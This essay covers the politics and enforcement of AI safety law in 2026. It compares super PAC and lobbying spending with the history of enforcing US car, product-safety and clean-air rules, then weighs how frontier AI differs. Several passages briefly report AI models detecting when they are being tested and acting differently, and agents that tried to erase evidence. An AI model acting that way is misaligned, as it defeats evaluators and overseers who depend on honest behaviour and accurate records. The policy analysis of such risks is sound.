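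Seven large technology companies spent $21.25 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). At that rate they would spend about $85 million in a year, more than all the AI super PACs spent on candidates. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

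Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." That was plainly wrong about spending on the elections. It is closer to the truth about lobbying, but companies lobby on many subjects, including copyright and defense contracts. Anthropic's lobbyists also argue for some safety rules, and Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the second quarter.

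The industry also left a lot of money unspent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the election ended. In late June, Meta had $65 million in two committees that had not yet spent anything, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). That $65 million is more than the whole safety and populist side spent on candidates all year. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, had given over $180 million to political groups by late September.

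The advocates spent more on candidates in 2026, but the companies could easily outspend them in 2028, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. As with the carmakers in 1966, the industry's actual spending is a poor measure of how much it could have spent.

The industry held back partly because its own people objected. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff complained, and a spokesman for Conway said that Conway regretted giving at all. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, describe OpenAI employees giving to the same side as their rival Anthropic, whereas General Motors did not have to worry that its engineers would give money to Nader.

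### Twenty-one million dollars on one primary

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who had cosponsored New York's RAISE Act. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

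Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman.

The result wasn't a clear victory for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Both candidates wanted rules, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. It does show that spending far more than the other side wasn't enough to win. Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to the issue.

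Leading the Future may have been trying to frighten other politicians as much as to keep Bores out of Congress. A legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill now knows that doing so could bring $8 million in attack advertisements, but also that Public First might spend more than that in reply.

Voters often couldn't tell that AI was the reason for the advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA," while another advertisement called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Such advertisements can make a winner grateful to the industry, but because they tell voters nothing about AI, winning gives the politician no reason to think that voters share the donor's views.

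### What the money won in November

After the primary, Leading the Future became cautious and spent mostly on safe seats. It entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Its largest bet was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

The table shows the candidates Gage names for the two main networks, leaving out Leading the Future's other safe seats.

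| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and party explains these results much better than AI does. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with eight for guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. In the one race where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

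The populist groups' record looks more impressive. Two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their separate tallies add up to 11 because both count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, who may have lost because of the Democratic wave. The wave can't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the spring, though that is only one race.

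Industry groups had predicted this argument and, in the last days of the campaign, accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for other people's victories, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accusation is mostly fair on the evidence so far. But politicians often respond to what they think happened, whether or not they are right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

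The most useful result for the safety movement may be the election of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and will represent San Francisco in Congress. Public First gave $3 million to a group backing Wiener in October alone. San Francisco was going to elect a Democrat in any case, so the money could only have influenced which Democrat won.

### A movement partly paid for by an AI company

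The older movements also took money from donors with interests of their own. The United Auto Workers were the largest donor to the first Earth Day, and trial lawyers paid for the states' tobacco suits in the hope of a share of any money recovered. Even the Ford Foundation, whose wealth came from stock in a car company, funded groups that wanted the Clean Air Act enforced.

But the Ford Motor Company did not control the foundation, which sold no cars itself. Anthropic sells the product that the laws would regulate and competes with the other companies they would cover. The Campaign Legal Center counts it as part of the industry for this reason, and Citation Needed, the site that produced the $79 million count, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would help its business.

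I don't think this makes the whole movement a front for Anthropic, because it has other donors, some of whom want things that Anthropic opposes. It is still a public-interest movement, since everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, whoever pays for the campaign. Much of the money came from someone with a great deal at stake, which is consistent with Olson's theory.

The risk is closer to the one with Ford, that funding determines which parts of the movement grow. Anthropic's money may help groups that want audits outgrow groups that want a halt, even if nobody asks any group to change its position. Over time, legislators could come to see audits as the most the movement wants.

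One test is whether groups that take Anthropic's money ever oppose it on something that would cost the company a lot. Public Citizen, which is suing Anthropic, doesn't take money from companies. Another test is what happens if Anthropic stops giving. In October it filed to sell shares to the public, reporting a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. New shareholders may not see why the company should pay for campaigns to regulate its own products.

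## Weak enforcement after the law is passed

The lawyers whom the Ford Foundation paid to make agencies carry out existing laws had a lot of work. A safety law usually leaves the details to an agency, which has to propose a rule, collect and answer comments, and publish a final version. Companies can then ask a court to strike the rule down. Congress also sets the agency's budget every year.

Industry has a bigger advantage in rulemaking than in the original vote. Hardly any voters will follow an argument about how to build a crash-test dummy, so politicians gain little by joining it. A carmaker with $100 million at stake in each of 50 rules can send engineers and lawyers to fight all 50, while an advocacy group with seven lawyers has to choose a few. If the agency loses in court, it has to start again, and the carmaker keeps selling the old design in the meantime.

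### Car standards in court

The car safety law of 1966 led to the agency now known as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, 2017) traces the agency's first 50 years. Congress wanted NHTSA to write standards that would push carmakers to develop safety equipment they would not have built otherwise. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also let it oversee recalls of defective cars.

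The agency began quickly. Its first standards mostly copied existing practice, as Congress had instructed, and by 1976 it had about 50, covering everything from brakes to rearview mirrors. But between 1968 and 1978 it lost six of the ten cases challenging its rules.

Judges wanted evidence that new equipment worked in ordinary use. The agency seldom had any, because its rules required equipment that hardly anyone had yet, and companies could sue before trying to comply. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted most of the agency's reasoning on automatic crash protection, but sent the rule back because it did not specify the test dummies precisely enough. In 1978 another court rejected important parts of a rule on antilock brakes for trucks.

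Carmakers fought minor rules as well as major ones. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that an industry executive had once said they did this to keep regulators too busy with little things to get to the big ones. The story is secondhand and comes from an opponent of the industry, but it fits what the companies did.

### The car that would not start

The 1972 ruling blocked the parts of the rule on air bags and automatic belts but left in place the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Lee Iacocca of Ford had promoted the device. The agency opposed it at first, but added it to the rule as an option in 1971, after Ford executives met President Nixon.

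Seat belt interlocks appeared in the 1974 models, and furious drivers wrote to Congress. Although supporters thought the device might save 10,000 lives a year, Congress banned it, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself a veto over some of the agency's future rules. The agency took most of the blame for the interlock, even though a carmaker had championed it.

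In the same 1974 law, Congress strengthened recalls by requiring carmakers to repair defects for free and letting the agency inspect factories and demand documents.

### From standards to recalls

Judges also treated recalls much more favorably. The agency had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody knew why and nobody had been hurt. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

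A recall has some of the political advantages of a scandal, because it involves a manufacturer to blame and an owner who might have died, while a standard that would make every steering column a little safer involves neither. But a recall only restores a car to its original design, and few crashes result from broken parts. In a 2008 federal study, vehicle condition caused 2.4 percent of crashes, and some of those involved worn tires or brakes. In one economic model, a recall reduces accidents involving the recalled type of car by about 10 percent, which would make recalls useful but no substitute for better designs.

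Lawyers and cost-benefit analysts gradually replaced engineers as the most powerful people at NHTSA. The engineer who ran its rulemaking office ended up at a research site in East Liberty, Ohio. Congress ordered air bags in 1991, 21 years after the agency's first proposal and eight years after the State Farm case. They became mandatory in all new cars starting with the 1998 models.

Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. About 98 percent of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later improvements to two of them. Rulemaking revived after 2002, but the agency mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid.

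The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes much of this account in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013). He notes that NHTSA's safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and that the average cost they added to a car rose from $268 in 1968–78 to $760 in 1991–2001. He also notes that manufacturers start many recalls themselves. Mashaw and Harfst answer that most of the extra cost came from air bags and side-impact protection, and that the added rules therefore achieved little else.

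The two sides agree that the agency went from issuing about 49 rules a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. Coglianese thinks smaller budgets, weaker public support and the normal life cycle of regulation explain this better than lost lawsuits do. That is hardly more encouraging for an outspent movement, which can expect budgets and public support to shrink when attention fades.

Capture by carmakers also doesn't fully explain the agency's weak enforcement. In their earlier book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst blame the legal system rather than industry pressure. Reason's *Trapped Inside the Safety Belt*, written around 1990, goes further and claims that safety groups with money from insurers and trial lawyers dominated the debate.

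Its main example is the Audi 5000, which some owners said accelerated on its own. After a television report in 1986, the agency pressed Audi to recall the car, then concluded in 1989 that drivers had probably stepped on the wrong pedal. By then Audi's American sales had fallen from 74,000 to 23,000. The case shows that advocates could still make the agency act on a reported defect that suited television coverage, but they had much less success with new standards.

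### How many lives the standards saved

The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's 'Unsafe at Any Speed'* (2015) gives Ditlow's estimate of 3.5 million deaths averted. Both this estimate and Nader's later figure of four million also include lives saved by safer roads and traffic laws.

The best federal estimate, from *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), is that safety equipment saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. The paper attributes 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to federal standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers adopted voluntarily. The agency was less careful in its press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, which credits all 860,000 to the standards.

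Even the lower number may be too high. Mashaw and Harfst examined an earlier federal study of 18 kinds of life-saving equipment in cars. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before a standard required them, and 14 were in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect. Some would have spread to the remaining cars without a standard. The federal study also estimated that, without any of this equipment, deaths per mile would have fallen by more than half between 1960 and 2002.

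Seat belts account for many of the lives saved, but they work only when people wear them. Fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983, and more than 80 percent did by 2007. State laws requiring seat belt use were responsible for much of that increase.

The standards still look well worth their cost. Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment they attribute to the standards cost $586 billion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel to carry it. They put the savings in medical bills, lost work, property damage and similar costs at about $2.3 trillion, almost four times as much, without counting the value of life itself. The benefits would exceed the costs even if the true effect were half as large.

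### Did safer cars make drivers careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that engineers had overlooked how drivers would respond to safer cars. If a crash becomes less dangerous, people have less reason to drive carefully. Suppose safer cars cut the chance of dying in a crash by a fifth, but drivers become less careful and have a quarter more crashes. The number of drivers killed stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and more pedestrians die because there are more crashes.

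Peltzman used trends from before the law to predict what the death rate would have been without it. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside them cancelled out the reduction. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints his boldest conclusion, that car safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate."

The federal estimates can't refute this, because they give the number of additional people who would have died in the same traffic if cars still had 1960 equipment. If people would have driven those cars more carefully, the estimates are too high.

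Other researchers challenged Peltzman's findings. Leon Robertson criticized his method in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), citing studies in which seat belts and federal standards substantially reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but much too little to cancel the benefit of the safety equipment. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's own model to richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking.

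Some studies have supported Peltzman. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated that the increase in risky driving was large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, note that most earlier tests had found some increase. But those tests used state or national totals, which can't show how individual drivers behaved.

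Laws requiring seat belt use are a cleaner test, because states adopted them at different times. If Peltzman is right, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise after a state passes one. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found no significant increase, although belts saved fewer lives than the government assumed.

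Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths outside vehicles showed no change in most versions of the analysis but rose in a few that gave more weight to populous states.

Drivers therefore probably offset some, but not all, of the benefit. Even if they offset a third, the federal figure of 552,174 would fall only to about 368,000.

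### The shrinking product safety commission

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 made safety standards hard to write. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to invite outsiders to draft each standard, and could normally write its own only if it received no suitable offer. Congress hoped this would give a small agency expertise it lacked. But trade associations had the engineers, and few consumer groups could afford to take part. In its first five years the commission finished only three standards, for swimming pool slides, safety glass and matchbooks. A federal appeals court struck down parts of the slide standard.

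Congress abolished this procedure in 1981 but gave industry a different advantage by requiring the commission to rely on an industry's voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the danger and most companies were likely to follow it. Voluntary standards can be quicker to write and easier to update, but a company facing a strict rule could now offer a milder voluntary standard and argue that the commission had to wait.

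The Reagan administration also cut the commission's staff sharply after complaints from business, as Claims Journal recounts. The table draws on *Testimony of Rachel Weintraub* (2007), GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1988) and the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Costs of Pander*. These sources don't all count staff in the same way.

| Year | Staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission |
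|---|---|
| 1974 | 786 |
| 1980 | 978 |
| April 1981 | 814 |
| August 1987 | 502 |
| 2008, as the president requested | 401 |
| 2011, as the president requested | 576 |

By 2007 the commission was responsible for more than 15,000 kinds of product and spent almost 90 percent of its budget on pay and rent. That year companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China with lead paint. *No more for product safety, please* (Henn, 2007) reports that one person tested all the country's toys for choking hazards. Nancy Nord, the commission's acting head, nevertheless opposed a bill that would have given it more money and power, complaining that the bill imposed too many new duties.

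President George W. Bush signed a reform in August 2008 that undid some of the damage, but only after a second scandal and 35 years after the first law. The reform set lead limits in the law itself, made the voluntary toy standard mandatory, and required independent laboratories to test children's products before sale. It also let state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules. The Center for Effective Government's *Product Safety Regulator May Lack Resources to Implement New Mandates, Safeguards* reports that the commission's budget rose 40 percent over the next few years.

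To keep the commission independent, Congress had given its members fixed terms so that a president couldn't easily fire them. In May 2025 President Trump fired three Democratic commissioners. A judge reinstated them, but the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again while the case continued. In June 2026 the Court ruled in another case that presidents may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An appeals court then upheld the product safety firings (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). The judge closed the case on November 30 (*Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

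The commission regained a quorum only on September 8, 2026, when a second new member took office (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Former employees fear that it is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The commission says its enforcement results are unprecedented, and its *Independent Inspector General Credits CPSC Leadership with Reversing Longstanding Management Failures* (2026) cites a watchdog's praise for its management. Good management may help, but USAFacts counts only 421 employees, about the same as before the 2007 recalls.

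### Clean air by a fixed date

The Clean Air Act of 1970 left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) less room to delay. The law itself specified how much car emissions had to fall and by when, and it gave states a deadline for meeting the EPA's air quality standards.

| Target | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent less hydrocarbon pollution from new cars | 1975 | Congress and the EPA postponed it to 1980 |
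| 90 percent less carbon monoxide from new cars | 1975 | They postponed it to 1981 |
| 90 percent less nitrogen oxide from new cars | 1976 | Congress weakened it in 1977, and new cars reached the original figure in the mid-1990s |
| Air quality standards for health | 1975 | Congress moved the date to 1982, then to 1987 for some cities, and in 1990 to as late as 2010 for Los Angeles |

The act worked even though every deadline in the table slipped. By the 1975 model year, most new cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. According to the EPA, combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew severalfold.

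The EPA estimated in 1997 that clean air rules had prevented 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. Like the car estimates, this one is generous, because the EPA assumed that pollution controls would otherwise have stayed as they were in 1970. States were already tightening their rules, and sulfur dioxide levels were falling in some large cities.

Congress also let any citizen sue a polluter for breaking the act, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the act required. A judge can easily tell whether the EPA has missed a deadline, even if the same judge may struggle to decide whether a safety rule is reasonable. In 1973, the Natural Resources Defense Council used the courts to make the EPA decide what to do about lead in gasoline, and later to make it set a limit on lead in the air. Lead pollution then fell by more than 90 percent.

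Citizen suits can also provoke a backlash. In 1972 the California cities of Riverside and San Bernardino won a court ruling requiring the EPA to produce a clean-air plan for the Los Angeles area. The only plan that could meet the deadline would have rationed gasoline severely enough to cut summer driving by about 80 percent. The EPA proposed it in January 1973 but never carried it out. As with the ignition interlock, the public turned against a rule that would change people's habits, but this time Congress postponed the deadlines and kept the law.

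### Who enforces the AI laws

When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, large developers had to publish their safety plans immediately, without waiting for an agency to write rules. The law avoids the long fights over standards that slowed NHTSA, but only by letting each company set its own standards.

In February the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's own plan therefore required safeguards that OpenAI had not used. OpenAI, which wrote the plan, answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

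Outsiders can't easily tell how well the state enforces the duty to report incidents either, because the reports are confidential. California's emergency services office will publish anonymous summaries starting in 2027. The duty may also be narrow, because a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach hurt no one. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might apply to agents that tried to erase evidence.

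Only California's attorney general can sue over these duties, and the maximum fine of $1 million is about a millionth of OpenAI's value. Employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger, so the people most likely to know about a violation can enforce part of the law themselves.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so the state has nothing to enforce yet. The law puts an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Charging AI companies the same way would protect the office from the kind of yearly budget cuts that shrank the product safety commission.

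The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies agree to share. No statute lets it require companies to submit a model or delay a release. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, its $15 million budget would cover 60 people and leave nothing for computers.

President Trump has relied on voluntary promises from the companies, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

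The accord's dates make it easy to notice if a company breaks its promise, and six firms agreeing to audits is more than SB 53 achieved. But nobody can go to court to enforce the accord itself. The promises resemble the voluntary standards of 1981 and could serve the same purpose if opponents of a law cite them as a reason to wait.

### Designs that last

| | Are there binding dates? | Who can enforce it? | Who checks the companies? |
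|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Yes | EPA, states and citizens | Government testing and monitoring |
| Product safety reform, 2008 | Yes, for some rules | The commission and state attorneys general | Independent laboratories, for children's products |
| SB 53, California | Yes | The attorney general | No required outside audit |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, from 2027 | The attorney general, with help from a new office | No required outside audit |
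| White House Accord | No, the dates are voluntary | No one | Auditors the companies hire |

The older laws suggest that advocates should write a few measurable duties with deadlines into the law, and let people outside the agency sue when someone fails to meet them. Advocates should also be cautious about requiring anything that annoys millions of users. An AI law that requires audits of models before release has an advantage, because most people would never notice the audits.

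The FRONTIER Act and Senator Cantwell's proposal would both add audits. An audit helps only if the auditor can report problems without losing the client, so it matters whether the company chooses the auditor and who sees the results. Audits also need a minimum standard, because an auditor who checks a company against its own vague plan will have little to report.

An agency's independence is harder to protect than it was in 1972. After the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, Congress probably couldn't stop a president from firing the heads of a new AI agency. That makes state enforcement more important, and federal preemption more damaging to the safety movement. If Congress overrides state laws on AI development, it could still let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it did for toys in 2008.

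## How frontier AI differs from cars, air pollution and cigarettes

Writers on technology have drawn opposite lessons from the car safety fight. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues that technology companies are repeating the old claim that regulation will destroy innovation, and should have to explain why it is true this time. Kenneth Whyte, the critic of Nader, warned in Quillette that politicians could damage Silicon Valley the way they damaged Detroit. Both assume that the car and technology industries are similar enough to compare.

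Scholars of AI governance have mostly debated comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear governance. Critics object that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, that private companies build it, and that inspectors can't track software as they track uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison because AI is so general, and Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) suggests copying the FDA instead. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful because the cases differ. If a rule worked only because uranium is easy to track, people should know that before they copy it for AI.

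The same defense works for comparisons with cars and cigarettes, as long as someone spells out the differences. Some differences affect whether a law passes, and others affect whether it would work.

| How AI differs | Passing a law | Making the law work |
|---|---|---|
| The worst harms are forecasts | Harder | Harder, because nobody can count the lives saved |
| No agreed test shows that a model is safe | Slightly harder | Much harder |
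| The technology changes in months | Mixed | Harder |
| The United States is competing with China | Harder | Harder without an agreement between them |
| The parties are more polarized | Harder | Harder, because Congress may not repair the law later |
| Many critics come from inside the industry | Easier | Mixed |

### Counted deaths and forecast deaths

In 1965, 49,163 people died on American roads. Advocates could cite that number, and a year later anyone could check whether it had changed. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that "real-world results, not speculative fears" should decide policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more careful objection that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate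 them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this objection in order to dispute it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after his veto, replies that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But physicists could calculate the explosion from theory, and no such theory predicts what a more capable model will do. Casper and colleagues have a better reply, that a clean record is weak evidence of safety too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

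Forecasts are also worse at getting people to act. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits the research on scandals. Americans might respond differently, but the gap is very large.

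Decades of road deaths were not enough to produce a car safety law, perhaps because people get used to such deaths. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in which a god offers to make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all of Calabresi's students refused, although they accepted cars, which killed more than 40 times as many people.

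The size of a disaster also doesn't predict the response. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (Pike, 2025) describes how software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation machine, killed or seriously injured six patients in the 1980s and led to international standards for medical software. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the government convicted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place.

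### Rules that came before a disaster

The best precedent for acting early is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and other biologists worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics, so they asked colleagues to stop some experiments. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that researchers in universities and industry all complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines on these rules, although the technique had not made anyone ill.

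Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* stresses the part Cambridge, Massachusetts, played in regulating recombinant DNA research, for which scientists usually get the credit. The mayor opened a public hearing on the evening the federal guidelines came out. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules, including laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so the rules evidently didn't drive it away.

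A later voluntary limit failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The work violated Chinese rules, and other researchers who knew about it had not stopped it.

Congress also regulated nuclear power before a reactor accident had harmed the American public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a reactor, and a 1954 law let companies build reactors under federal license. This is a less clear case of foresight, because Hiroshima had already shown what nuclear energy could do. But RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions that shock at the bombings doesn't fully explain the later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

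In both cases the government already had power over the people it wanted to regulate. NIH paid for much of the DNA research, and the Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear fuel. Neither industry really existed yet, so there was no rich industry to oppose regulation. In 1977, members of Congress proposed bills to extend the DNA rules to private companies, but none passed. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so the government can't control them by threatening to withhold grants. The precedents show that governments can act on a forecast, but they don't show that an outspent movement can make them do it.

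### A car on rollers

Doctors already had a list of fixes for cars before Congress acted. Whyte cites estimates that energy-absorbing steering columns saved 79,989 lives between 1960 and 2012 and that better door locks saved 42,135. The Clean Air Act went further by demanding emissions cuts that carmakers did not yet know how to make. But an engineer could measure a car's exhaust emissions by running it on rollers, and the company and the government would get about the same number.

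Nobody can do this for the safety of a frontier model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and notes that models can often detect when someone is testing them. According to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing to sell shares that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify."

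A regulator would need about three million trials without a disaster to be 95 percent sure that a model does something disastrous in fewer than one in a million uses. Running that many trials is easier with software than with cars, since a computer can do it cheaply. But the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which regulators can't take for granted.

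Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators could also monitor AI models in ordinary use, but if the danger is a catastrophe, they might find it too late. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to behave differently in tests, whereas an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

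Requiring AI companies to prove that a model is safe, as drug companies must for medicines, shifts the burden of proof to them but doesn't establish how to test for safety. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The government would also need many more experts. Kornbluh notes that the FDA spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, far more than the federal AI testing center's entire budget.

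Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution by separating "substantive" rules, which limit what a company may do with a model, from "process" rules, which cover how it does its work. A ban on releasing dangerous models needs a reliable test, but governments can require companies to register models, report incidents or write down known risks without one. Ignorance about the risks is a reason to impose these duties sooner. Without them, companies have an incentive not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer might find the documents.

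This is a good argument for passing a modest law first. But an incident report doesn't make a model safer unless someone acts on it, just as a nutrition label doesn't make food healthier by itself.

### Months instead of decades

AI can change faster than agencies write safety rules. Air bags became mandatory in all new cars 28 years after the government first proposed requiring them. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reported a consensus that AI models could not complete programming projects that lasted several days. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agency that had started writing a rule based on what models could do in mid-2025 might still have been responding to public comments at that point.

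The best response is to write laws that work even when the agency is slow. Kornbluh proposes deadlines with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it set dates after which burying untreated waste would be illegal unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed giving federal experts six months to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level.

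Some duties also go out of date more slowly than others because they don't depend on what the newest model can do. For example, in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) proposes requiring companies to register models, report incidents by a fixed deadline and let auditors into their testing environments.

AI's speed may even help a law pass, because new incidents occur every few months. Evidence against cigarettes built up slowly, since lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. But the tobacco campaign could lose for 40 years and still save millions of lives when it won, whereas an AI law that took 40 years to pass would come too late if the worst forecasts are right.

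### Competition with China

Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, gives a strong version of the China argument, that federal control would be the quickest way to give China "an unassailable lead." Advocates of car safety did not face this objection. Whyte describes how leaders of both parties in the 1950s saw consumer spending, including on cars, as part of the contest with the Soviet Union, but nobody thought that safety features such as padded dashboards would help the Soviets win. Imported cars also had to meet American standards. An American AI law could cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but not what Chinese companies build for their own government.

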